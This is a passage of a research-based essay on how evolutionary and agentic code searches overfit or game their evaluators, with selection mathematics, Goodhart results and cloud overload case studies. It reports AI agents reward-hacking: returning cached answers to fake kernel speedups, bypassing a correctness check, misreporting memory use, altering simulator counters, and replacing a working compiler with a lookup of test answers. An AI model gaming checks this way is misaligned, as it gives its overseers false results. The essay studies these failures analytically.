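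Gallego had accidentally disclosed the held-out setting in three task descriptions, and some programs contained code written specially for it. He reran those tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four special cases that depended on it disappeared when he removed it. In most of these cases, the more general program still did well, so the leak had made little difference. The exception was GPT-5.5's program for Kyber, which in the new runs reached 2.31 times the starting speed on the held-out setting with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it.

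The sorting task is the clearest case of ordinary overfitting. Gemini's program was very efficient on the test data, which spread the points evenly over the buckets. In the held-out data, a single bucket received about 38% of the points, so the threads had to wait for one another and the program lost almost all of its gain.

The other 37 wins, or 70%, did transfer. Excluding the four programs that contained special code for a disclosed setting leaves 33, or 62%. Many of these were large improvements to the method itself. For the table lookup proof, other programs were 4.8 to 27 times as fast on a type of number the search had never used.

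Most of the failures were mild. At the held-out setting, four of the 16 programs ran at about the same speed as the starting program, and eight were slower by 12% or less. Two were far slower, and two gave wrong results. It is debatable whether the milder cases count as "gaming", because programmers often write a fast path for the common case. Meta did so with its convolution kernel, but its software switches to the chip maker's library for other inputs, while the programs in Gallego's tasks had no fallback when the setting changed.

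The 30% is also a rough figure. The standard 95% interval for 16 out of 53 is about 20% to 44%, and the experiment used one chip and one run per combination of task and model. Gallego repeated three of the runs with Opus. The proof step again became slower at the held-out setting, by almost exactly the same amount, but through a different shortcut. The GF(2¹²⁸) win didn't recur, as none of the ten new candidates beat the starting program. A language model sorted the cases into failure modes under written rules, and a second model agreed with it in 15 of 21 cases. The speeds don't depend on this sorting. Gallego also proves a bound on how far a search can inflate its score through the feedback it receives.

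A much older experiment shows that designs can overfit even when they are tested on real hardware. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that could tell a low tone from a higher one, scoring every candidate on a physical, reconfigurable chip. The winner worked, but it performed worse when he disabled certain cells that had no visible connection to the output, and also when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the part of the chip where he had tested it.

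### Longer searches

The highest failure rate comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by the company Weco AI. Three language models optimized code over 100 steps, using a tree search that kept building on the best versions. The models could see only their results on a quick test, the proxy. The researchers then checked the code on a harder task closer to real use. On kernels, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the proxy score without improving performance on the harder task. On programming contest puzzles, such as packing and scheduling, the figure was 46.8%.

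The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its definition covers more than reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study with its details. For each of 43 kernel tasks, the proxy was the kernel's own speed and the real task was the speed of training a whole model with it. A kernel counted as hacked if it was faster by itself but training with it failed or was no faster. That includes genuine improvements to kernels that account for too little of the training time for the gain to be measurable. On the ten puzzles, the proxy was a small set of test cases and the real task was the full set. Passing the small set but failing the full one is overfitting, as the study itself says.

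The 73.8% figure is best read as the share of all kernel optimizations that looked like progress on the proxy but were worth nothing to someone training a model. It doesn't separate kernels that cheated from kernels that were actually faster but unimportant.

The study also found that the problem grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Its abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, while the main text calls them the gap between success on the proxy and success on the real task. The two are the same if every optimization that helps on the real task also helps on the proxy.

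The failure rate probably grows because an agent finds most of the real improvements early, and later steps increasingly find changes that help only on the proxy. But the rise doesn't mean the programs got worse in real use. A task counts as hacked only if its proxy score improved, and after 10 steps some tasks may not have improved at all. If one of these tasks improves only on the proxy at step 80, the failure rate rises even if the program is no worse than at the start.

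The researchers also had the models check whether they were exploiting the test. On kernels, this cut the rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two versions of the procedure and had no effect in two others. On the puzzles, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

A longer search can also replace a real solution with one that does well only on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues had agents write entire programs, from small data readers to an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features. On one task, the search first produced a genuine 7,900-line C compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then found a 2,900-line program that compiled nothing and instead recognized the test inputs and looked up stored answers. The search chose this program because it passed 97% of the visible tests,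 though it passed none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in those experiments. More often, features that worked separately failed when used together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share the information needed for a combined query. More search didn't eliminate the gap between visible and hidden results, and in the worst cases the gap often grew.

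The failure rate can also fall during a search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another agent whose job was to improve programs. Over eight days, the system kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on hidden tests. On kernel tasks that played no part in this selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% during the run. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%. The search optimized the agents, not the kernels, and it used a score that the agents couldn't see while they worked. How the failure rate changes in a longer search therefore seems to depend heavily on what the search selects for.

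### Scores that were wrong from the start

Reward hacking in the strict sense is easiest to see when a program changes the numbers that determine its score. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) reports this in trials with caches, which are small, fast memories. When a cache is full, a rule decides what to throw out. The researchers let Claude Opus 4.5 write such rules freely and tested them in a simulator on ten records of real storage traffic.

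The simulator relied on each rule to report how much memory it used for its own notes on every stored item. Several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let them store more than the cache could hold, so more of the requested data was already there. That part of the gain would disappear on a real machine with a fixed amount of memory. After the researchers corrected the reports by hand, the best rule still beat the simplest standard rule by 1.2% to 13.66%.

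In a second trial, they gave the model tools for reading the simulator's code and running tests. Four of the ten resulting rules changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another had a double-free bug, which means it could release the same piece of memory twice and so crash a program or corrupt its data. The bug was in the code for deleting a particular item on request. The tests only removed items to make room for new ones, so they never ran that code, and the rule scored well.

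The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for some of these counts. According to the appendix, for example, all fifty rules in the first trial under-reported their memory. The trials are good evidence that such failures happen and that tests can miss them, but they don't provide a reliable rate. Dwivedula and colleagues used the trials to argue for a restricted programming language that rules out memory bugs.

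Kernel tests have similar loopholes. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents speed up parts of a language model, and early runs appeared to make them more than 1,000 times faster. The test ran each kernel repeatedly on inputs stored at the same place in memory. An agent had added code that computed the answer once and returned the saved copy after that. The answers were correct, so the kernel passed, but in real use the inputs keep changing and the saved copies would be useless. The researchers noticed because the speedup was implausibly large, and a loophole worth 5% would have been much easier to miss.

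In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel, listed as about 150 times as fast, was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory.

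### Lost benefit, silent error and harm to others

Most of the failures in these studies are *lost benefits*: the design works, but it saves less than expected from its score, or it is slower than what it replaced. This mainly hurts the owner, who can usually detect it by timing the whole system before and after the change. Oliaro and colleagues measured lost benefits directly. Gallego did too, and they account for 14 of his 16 failures if the two harmless cases are included. The Weco AI study also measured them, but its kernel figure combines useless gains with outright failures.

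A *silent error* is a wrong result that comes without a crash or a warning. Silent errors were less common, appearing in 15 of Oliaro and colleagues' 110 trials and in 2 of Gallego's 53 wins. The researchers found them because they had a correct answer to compare with. In real use, the same errors could continue for a long time. A program can also contain a fault that has not yet caused a problem, as with the double-free bug.

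*Harm to others* means damage to people who neither chose the design nor benefit from it, such as the families at the school in the parcel example. None of the studies measured it. They used benchmarks and simulators, with no customers or bystanders, and even their more realistic tests measured only speed and correctness.

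## How far can selection push effects that the score leaves out?

Nobody has measured how much evolved designs harm outsiders, but the mathematics of selection gives some idea of how far a search could push an effect that it doesn't score. If the candidates are independent, an effect weakly correlated with the score hardly changes, even when the search tries a million of them. The effect can change much more when each round builds on the last winner, and the danger is greatest when raising the score uses up a resource that the effect also depends on.

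### Independent candidates

Suppose a language model writes N delivery rules independently from the same prompt, and the parcel firm installs the one with the highest score. As before, h is a rule's score and u is an effect the score leaves out, here the number of vans that pass the school each day.

The firm chooses by score alone, so if u is independent of h, the winner's school traffic has the same distribution as that of a rule picked at random, however large N is. Zero correlation between u and h doesn't guarantee this. If the best-scoring and worst-scoring rules both send many vans past the school, the correlation can be zero, but the winner will still bring heavy traffic.

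Now suppose h and u are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the average of u changes in a straight line with h. Measure both in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from their averages, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

u = ρh + √(1 − ρ²) · e

where e has an average of zero and is independent of h. Selection raises h and leaves e alone. The winner's expected u is therefore ρ · m(N), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

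| Candidates, N | Expected maximum, m(N) | Shift in u if ρ = 0.1 | Shift in u if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.49 | 2.43 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 3.0 |

Suppose the average candidate rule sends 40 vans past the school, with a standard deviation of 10 across rules, and ρ is 0.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 rules would then send about 43 vans past the school on average, and the best-scoring of a million about 45. Chance still affects any single winner's school traffic more than selection does. The best-scoring of 1,000 rules has above-average school traffic about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule picked at random.

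The expected maximum grows without limit, but only about as fast as √(2 ln N). With ρ = 0.1, shifting u by one standard deviation would take nearly 10²³ candidates. The correlation matters far more than the size of the search. A thousand candidates at ρ = 0.5 shift u more than a billion candidates at ρ = 0.1.

A similar limit holds even if u and h are related in some other way. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the winner's distribution differs from that of a single sample by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) converts such a divergence into a cap on how far selection can move the average of any quantity whose extreme values are rare enough. If extremes of u are no more common than under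 a normal distribution, the cap is the square root of twice the divergence. That is 3.4 standard deviations for a thousand candidates and 5.1 for a million, only slightly more than the jointly normal model gives for ρ = 1.

### Rare disasters

Even if selection shifts the average only slightly, the winner might have a rare but disastrous flaw. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a bound on the expected harm from *quantilizers*, systems that rank possible actions by score and then pick one at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm of picking from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of picking from all the actions, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times, because restricting the choice to the top 1% makes any given action at most 100 times as likely. The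 argument requires a measure of harm that can't be negative.

The same kind of bound applies to taking the best of N independent samples. If each sample has some bad property with probability p, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than Np. The winner is one of those samples, so its chance of having the property is also at most Np, however the property and the score are related. For example, if one candidate in a million has a dangerous flaw, the best of a thousand has it with probability at most one in a thousand.

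The bound is usually much higher than the actual probability. Suppose a rule counts as terrible if its school traffic is more than three standard deviations above average. In the jointly normal model, about 0.135% of single candidates are terrible. With ρ = 0.1, the best of 1,000 candidates is terrible about 0.36% of the time. This is less than three times the rate for a single candidate, while the bound allows up to 1,000 times.

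Selection also has less effect when there are few possible artifacts. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples a search takes, the probability of the preferred output can only rise from one half to nearly one, so it at most doubles.

The bound protects against an effect only if that effect is rare enough in the starting distribution. If the language model writes a certain security flaw into one program in fifty, the bound gives no protection in a search of fifty or more candidates. MIRI notes that quantilizers also depend strongly on their starting distribution and perform poorly in repeated games.

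### Rounds that build on the last winner

AlphaEvolve and similar systems build new candidates from earlier winners, so they select repeatedly. If each round produces n candidates and the best becomes the parent for the next round, selection makes any given edit at most n times as likely in that round. These factors multiply over G rounds, so a particular sequence of edits can become up to nᴳ times as likely as it would be if the same model made G edits in a row without selection. Ten candidates per round for six rounds take 60 evaluations and allow a factor of up to a million, whereas picking the best of 60 independent candidates allows a factor of at most 60.

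A combination lock shows that the larger factor isn't just an artifact of the proof. The code has six digits, and a blind chain that adds one random digit per round finds it about once in a million attempts. If the search instead tries ten random digits in each round and keeps a correct one when it finds it, each round succeeds about 65% of the time. The search then finds the whole code about 7.6% of the time, or about 76,000 times as often as the blind chain. Sixty random guesses at the complete code would succeed only about 60 times in a million.

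This is how an evolutionary search can find programs that a language model would almost never write in one attempt. A search can build up a harmful property in the same way, but only if the steps toward it tend to raise the score, as each correct digit does.

In the jointly normal model, repeated selection also shifts u much further than a single selection does. Choosing the best of ten candidates shifts u by 1.54ρ on average. If the next round's candidates vary around the winner just as widely, with the same correlation, the shifts add up. With ρ = 0.1, 100 rounds move u by an average of 15.4 times its standard deviation within one round. Choosing the best of a thousand independent candidates, which requires the same number of evaluations, would move it by only 0.32 standard deviations.

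Animal breeders have long used this kind of calculation to predict how traits change over generations. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply it to language models that rewrite their own instructions. Their experiments suggest why the total of 15.4 is probably much too high for a real search. The first rewrite often helped a lot, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. In the model above, u moves by ρ standard deviations for each standard deviation gained in h, so u stops moving when the score stops improving.

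More rounds don't always bring more progress, either. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks and varied how they split the budget between more runs and longer runs. The best split depended on the method, the task and the total budget. On one task, the best number of rounds was well below the usual number. The number of candidates alone is therefore a poor guide to selection pressure.

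With ten candidates in each of 100 rounds, nᴳ is 10¹⁰⁰, and the bound rules out nothing of practical interest. This isn't evidence of harm, because the same factor applies to harmless and beneficial properties, and a harmful property may become rarer during the search. If changes in u are independent of the scores throughout a run, the winner's u will have the same distribution as in the blind chain, however large nᴳ is. To predict harm, one needs a reason why harmful designs would score well.

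### Winners that were partly lucky

*Goodhart's law* is the best-known general reason to distrust a high score. Its popular form is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark, about monetary policy, in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

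The adage doesn't specify how much worse the measure becomes. To work this out, researchers usually write the score as the sum of the design's true value and an error. The true value covers everything people care about, including effects the evaluator ignores. An unscored harm is therefore part of the error, because it makes the score higher than the true value.

The mildest problem is the *optimizer's curse*, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named. Suppose three options are equally good, and someone estimates each one's value with a random error of one standard deviation. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, because choosing the highest favors overestimates. With 1,000 equally good options, the figure would be 3.24, the expected maximum from the table above.

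The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If those values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper. The original gave 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation.

This result requires only that the scores contain random error. The chosen option will tend to do worse than its estimate, but that doesn't mean it was a bad choice. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet.

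In a preregistered experiment, Hu and Tang measured this disappointment in loops that reused the same test questions to score four new instructions each round. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Many of the loops still made real progress. On a task of classifying questions by type, a small model gained about 14 points with 16 test questions and 24 with 256.

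In theory, a loop can get steadily worse while it reports steady progress. If every proposed change is slightly harmful and the search scores each one on fresh questions, it will still sometimes accept a change that scores well by luck. Hu and Tang's early runs on bank customers' questions seemed to show such a decline, but the preregistered runs didn't confirm it. In the preregistered runs, scores rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on fresh questions fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

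There is no reason to expect luck in the scores to send more vans past a school. When a search rewards lucky candidates, it selects less strongly for short routes, and therefore less strongly for the unscored effects that come with them.

### Errors of extreme size

The problem is worse if a few candidates have enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large values are rare but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when someone accepts only candidates that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold without limit.

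When the score's error is independent of true value, the effect of stricter selection provably depends on the tails of their distributions. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to that of an unselected candidate as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

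Suppose, as a rough example, that one kernel in 10,000 has a bug that makes it appear hundreds or thousands of times faster than it is. A search of 100 candidates will probably include none of these, so it will choose a kernel that is fast. A search of a million will include about 100, and the one with the largest error will win, even though its real speed will be roughly average. The kernel that seemed 1,000 times faster because it reused stored answers had this kind of error.

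The "catastrophe" in the paper's title is thus the loss of all benefit from selection. Independence keeps the result from being worse than an average candidate. Such a result can still hurt a firm, because its current rule may be much better than the average candidate a language model writes.

When error and true value are not independent, stronger selection can make results worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors tend to occur in the designs with the lowest true value. As the selection threshold rises, average true value falls toward its minimum. If error and true value are jointly normal, true value keeps rising with the threshold as long as it varies more than the error does, even if the two are correlated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimization also stays useful when true value has a heavier tail than the error,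 as it might if a few designs are breakthroughs.

Which case applies is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Nobody appears to have tested the simulators and speed tests that score evolved programs in this way. A fixed upper limit on the score would rule out the theorem's infinite threshold, but a program with a bug could still reach the maximum and be selected.

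### Effects that compete with the score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how optimization can cause harm without bad luck or bugs. In the model, people care about several attributes and want more of each, but a constraint, such as a fixed budget, limits how much of everything is possible at once. The optimizer's score includes only some of these attributes, and the optimizer raises that score as high as the constraint allows.

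Their first theorem states that if this process settles down, every neglected attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower a neglected attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the process would not yet have settled down.

This alone doesn't prove harm, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem adds two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for example, when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. The second condition is that the minimum of at least one neglected attribute is low enough. When both hold, complete optimization leaves people below any level of well-being chosen in advance.

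A hypothetical scheduler illustrates these conditions. A data center has 100 machines, and each busy machine earns one unit a day. Idle machines are a reserve for breakdowns and sudden demand. With y machines in reserve, shortages cost an average of 400/y units a day. The evaluator scores the scheduler only on how many machines are busy.

| Busy machines (the score) | Reserve | Cost of shortages | Net value |
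|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 95 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| 98 | 2 | 200 | −102 |

Starting from a reserve of 40 machines, raising the score makes the company better off until 80 machines are busy. Raising it further makes the company worse off, and with almost no reserve the losses are enormous. If the operators always hold back at least 10 machines, the worst outcome is a net value of 50, the same as at the start. Whether the theorem implies a disaster therefore depends on the minimum level of the neglected attribute, which people can sometimes set.

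The result also depends on how far the search gets. Every machine put to work leaves the reserve, so the correlation between score and reserve is −1. Suppose the reserve varies among candidate rules with a standard deviation of two machines. Choosing the best of 1,000 independent candidates cuts the reserve from 40 machines to about 33.5, and choosing the best of a million cuts it to about 30. Both changes increase net value. If the search instead runs in rounds of ten candidates, each built on the previous round's winner, the reserve falls by about three machines a round as long as the candidates keep varying as much. After ten rounds and only 100 evaluations, the reserve is down to about 9 machines, and net value is lower than at the start.

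The other results matter less for this scheduler. If the simulator is noisy, the optimizer's curse makes the winner's score overstate how busy the machines will be, but the noise also slows the loss of reserve. The heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply directly, because at most 100 machines can be busy. A candidate would still win, though, if a bug reported 100 busy machines for it.

This trade-off may be weaker for Google's real scheduling rule, because the stranded capacity it recovers was of little use as a reserve. Empty machines, which its formula leaves out, would be more like the reserve in this example.

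### Feedback and the number of test cases

Feedback also gives a search information about its test cases, which can inflate its score. Gallego proves a bound on this inflation that depends on k, the number of bits of feedback, and on N, which here means the number of test cases rather than candidates. If the feedback shows only whether each new program beat the old one, the search receives one bit per round.

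The proof counts the possible histories of a search. With k bits of feedback there are at most 2ᵏ different histories, and they contain at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidate programs in all. For a program fixed in advance, the average score on N random test cases is usually close to the true average, and a large overestimate becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. Adding up the small chances for all the possible programs shows that, with probability 1 − β, no program in the search has a score inflated by more than

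B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. For large k, the bound grows as √(k/N). Doubling the feedback therefore requires about twice as many test cases for the same guarantee. The factor nᴳ comes from the same kind of counting: choosing one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits, and G such choices allow nᴳ different outcomes.

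The guarantee is weak for small tests. With three test cases and ten rounds of one bit each, the bound at 95% confidence is that scores could be inflated by up to 1.33 times their whole range, which rules out nothing. Limiting the inflation to a tenth of the range would take about 530 test cases. Gallego's kernel searches used about three test settings each and returned detailed speed measurements, which came to roughly 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, limiting the inflation to a tenth of the range would take about 67,000 test cases.

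Gallego also proves that a search can reach this rate of growth if its programs can recognize the test cases. In a random sample, some kinds of case turn up more often than others by chance. By comparing programs, a search can find these kinds and build a program that does well on them and badly on the rest. The program's score goes up while its true average stays the same. With 48 test cases of 12 kinds, six comparisons are enough to raise the score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and in simulations it rose by about 14 points. Recognizing individual cases raises the score much less if they come from a range too large to list, but a program can still exploit a general pattern in the test data.

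The bound covers only inflated scores, so testing on more orders would not keep the parcel firm's vans away from the school. Results can also be good even when the bound rules nothing out. It gave no guarantee for Gallego's kernels, yet most of their wins transferred.

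## What happens when users and surrounding systems react?

The mathematics of selection treats an unscored effect as a fixed property of each candidate. But both the effect and the score can change after deployment, as people and machines respond to the winner. Suppose the parcel firm's new rule always serves the edge of town last. Some customers there tire of waiting and have their parcels sent to lockers in the center, so the mix of addresses no longer matches the one in the evaluator. Held-out orders couldn't have revealed this, however many months they covered, because customers placed them while the vans were following the old rule.

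### Rules that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it expects to default, which makes default more likely.

D(θ) is the data that arises once a model with settings θ is in use. Ordinary testing measures a new model's error on data that arose under an earlier model. Once in use, the new model makes its errors on D(θ), which can change whenever θ does. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on D(θ). It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use produces.

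Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A known feature X is either 1 or −1. The forecast chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the real chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the response to the forecast. Before anyone uses a forecast, the best fit to the data is θ = μ. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the three values compare as follows when X = 1.

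| Rule | θ | Forecast | Real chance after the response | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the old data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best after the response | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable rule is accurate, but the rule in the last row has the lowest error even though its forecasts are exaggerated. More extreme forecasts push the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict.

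In the example, retraining on fresh data moves θ from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually settles at the stable rule, 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable rule if the response is weak enough and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal rules are close together. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle, or it may settle on a bad rule. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it converges on the rule with the highest error after people respond.

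*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle of optimizing a model and then deploying it, which shifts the data. A search on recorded data carries out only the optimization step. One advantage of leaving out reactions is that the search can't reward a rule for changing how customers behave, because no candidate can alter last year's orders. A search that scored candidates on live results could reward such a rule, much as the best rule in the table gains by pushing the coin.

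Nobody appears to have measured this kind of feedback for an evolved artifact. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a real data set but simulated the responses. The feedback could plausibly occur with Coolblue's demand forecast. If a forecast is too low, the shop buys too few washing machines, sells only those, and ends up with sales records that seem to confirm the forecast. The company's penalty for underestimating demand works against this, but Coolblue hasn't reported whether the effect occurs.

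### Running closer to full capacity

Data centers need spare capacity because work arrives unevenly. For a single server, with requests that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

average delay = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A server that can process 100 requests a second has an average delay, including waiting and processing, of 20 milliseconds at 50% load, 100 milliseconds at 90%, 200 milliseconds at 95% and a full second at 99%. Going from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the delay. Large groups of servers sharing one queue can run closer to their limit before delays rise steeply, but the steep rise still happens near full capacity.

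Scoring a search on utilization therefore rewards designs that use up slack, as in the invented data center that lost its reserve machines. The Borg rule needn't use up slack, because it recovers stranded capacity. If usable capacity grows from 100 units to 100.7 and Google adds 0.7 units of work, the difference between capacity and work in the formula stays the same, and so does the delay. Slack would shrink only if Google added more than 0.7 units of work, or if the rule filled reserve machines.

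A system with little spare capacity can also suffer a *metastable failure*, in which a temporary problem overloads the system and the overload continues after the problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes many such incidents in a single framework. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the paper on his blog, thought it was important but overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

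In the framework, a *stable* system has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A *vulnerable* system copes with its normal load but may not recover from a surge. Operators often choose to run vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

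Better algorithms can make this kind of vulnerability worse. If a search raised the share of requests answered by the cache to 95%, the operator could double the traffic to 6,000 requests a second, and a cache failure would then send the database twenty times the traffic it can handle. Google DeepMind's May 2026 review reports that AlphaEvolve took two days, rather than months, to find more efficient rules for deciding what a cache should discard. It doesn't describe the caches or how much traffic depends on them, so we don't know whether those rules carry this risk.

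Retries are the most common reason an overload sustains itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. A short surge does no lasting harm if the queue clears quickly. But once the wait exceeds four steps, each request reaches the server at least twice, so 30 new requests per step become at least 60 arrivals. The server then spends much of its time on requests it has already answered, and the queue keeps growing after the surge ends.

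Farahbakhsh and colleagues define the underlying fault as a cycle in which parts that are stable alone, here the clients and the server, destabilize one another. They argue that poor scheduling turns this fault into a failure. In the simulation, serving original requests before retries can prevent the collapse without adding capacity. An evolved scheduling rule could help or hurt, depending on whether the evaluator included surges and retries. Benchmarks have already shown a simpler version of this interaction problem, in which evolved-style kernels worked separately but broke when combined.

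Real incidents follow the same pattern. Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations and found that retries sustained more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, were metastable.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a later case, from October 2025. A timing bug removed the network addresses of a database service, and engineers restored them within three hours. The system that manages physical servers then had so many connections to renew that each attempt expired before it could finish, which created more attempts. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines, and needed another three hours to get the system working again. The bug was in conventional automation, and there is no sign that an evolved rule was involved.

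Microsoft's Exchange email service failed for nearly 18 hours in November 2026. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's explanation and internet traffic data, traces the failure to a code change in July. The change introduced a bug that appeared only under load on servers with many processor cores. Microsoft had run its load tests on smaller servers, so the bug went unnoticed for over three months. It caused the failure when extra traffic had moved onto the affected servers and nearly 14% of capacity was out of service. As servers came back, waiting traffic overloaded them again. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above normal, while responses stayed about 73% below normal.

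Microsoft's tests had the same weakness as an evaluator whose model differs from the production machines, but nothing in the published explanation links the July change to an automated search. All the failures in Huang and colleagues' study predate AlphaEvolve. No public report describes the Borg rule causing an overload, an outage or any other failure of this kind. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because Google has published little about the rule's side effects.

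Overload is still a common danger. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) groups most major cloud incidents into three areas, one of which is saturation, where a resource has reached its limit. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. A search could include such a model in its evaluator and score candidates on how they recover from a surge.

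### Designs fitted to the expected shocks

Optimizing a system for known dangers can make it more fragile to unknown ones, even when it has plenty of spare capacity. Carlson and Doyle introduced a model of this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* in 1999. Systems in their model perform very well under the disturbances their designers expected but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

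Their standard example is a forest in which a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer places firebreaks to save as many trees as possible, given where sparks usually fall. A simplified version has 100 trees in a row and ten firebreaks. If 99% of sparks hit the eastern half, the best plan puts one break in the middle and nine in the east, which leaves ten eastern blocks of 5 trees and one western block of 50. The average fire then destroys 5.45 trees, compared with about 9 if the breaks were evenly spaced.

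If the weather changes and half the sparks fall in the west, the average loss rises to 27.5 trees under the optimized plan but stays at about 9 under the evenly spaced plan. Any test on past sparks would have favored the optimized plan, including a test on held-out sparks from the same years.

This fragility comes partly from scoring designs by their average result. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a reply to Carlson and Doyle, proposes a risk-averse alternative that gives up some yield to avoid total ruin. In the row of trees, a designer who minimizes the average of the squared loss moves one firebreak from the east to the middle of the western block. The worst fire now destroys 25 trees instead of 50, while the average loss rises only from 5.45 to 5.75. An evaluator could penalize large losses in this way, but only for the kinds of shock that someone had thought to include.

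Carlson and Doyle also hoped to explain why the sizes of disasters often follow a power law, with many small events and a few enormous ones. *Re-inventing Willis* reworks their derivation and finds that it obtains a power law for failure sizes only by assuming other power laws at the start. The fragility in the forest example doesn't depend on this derivation, but the model gives no general estimate of how often optimized systems should fail disastrously.

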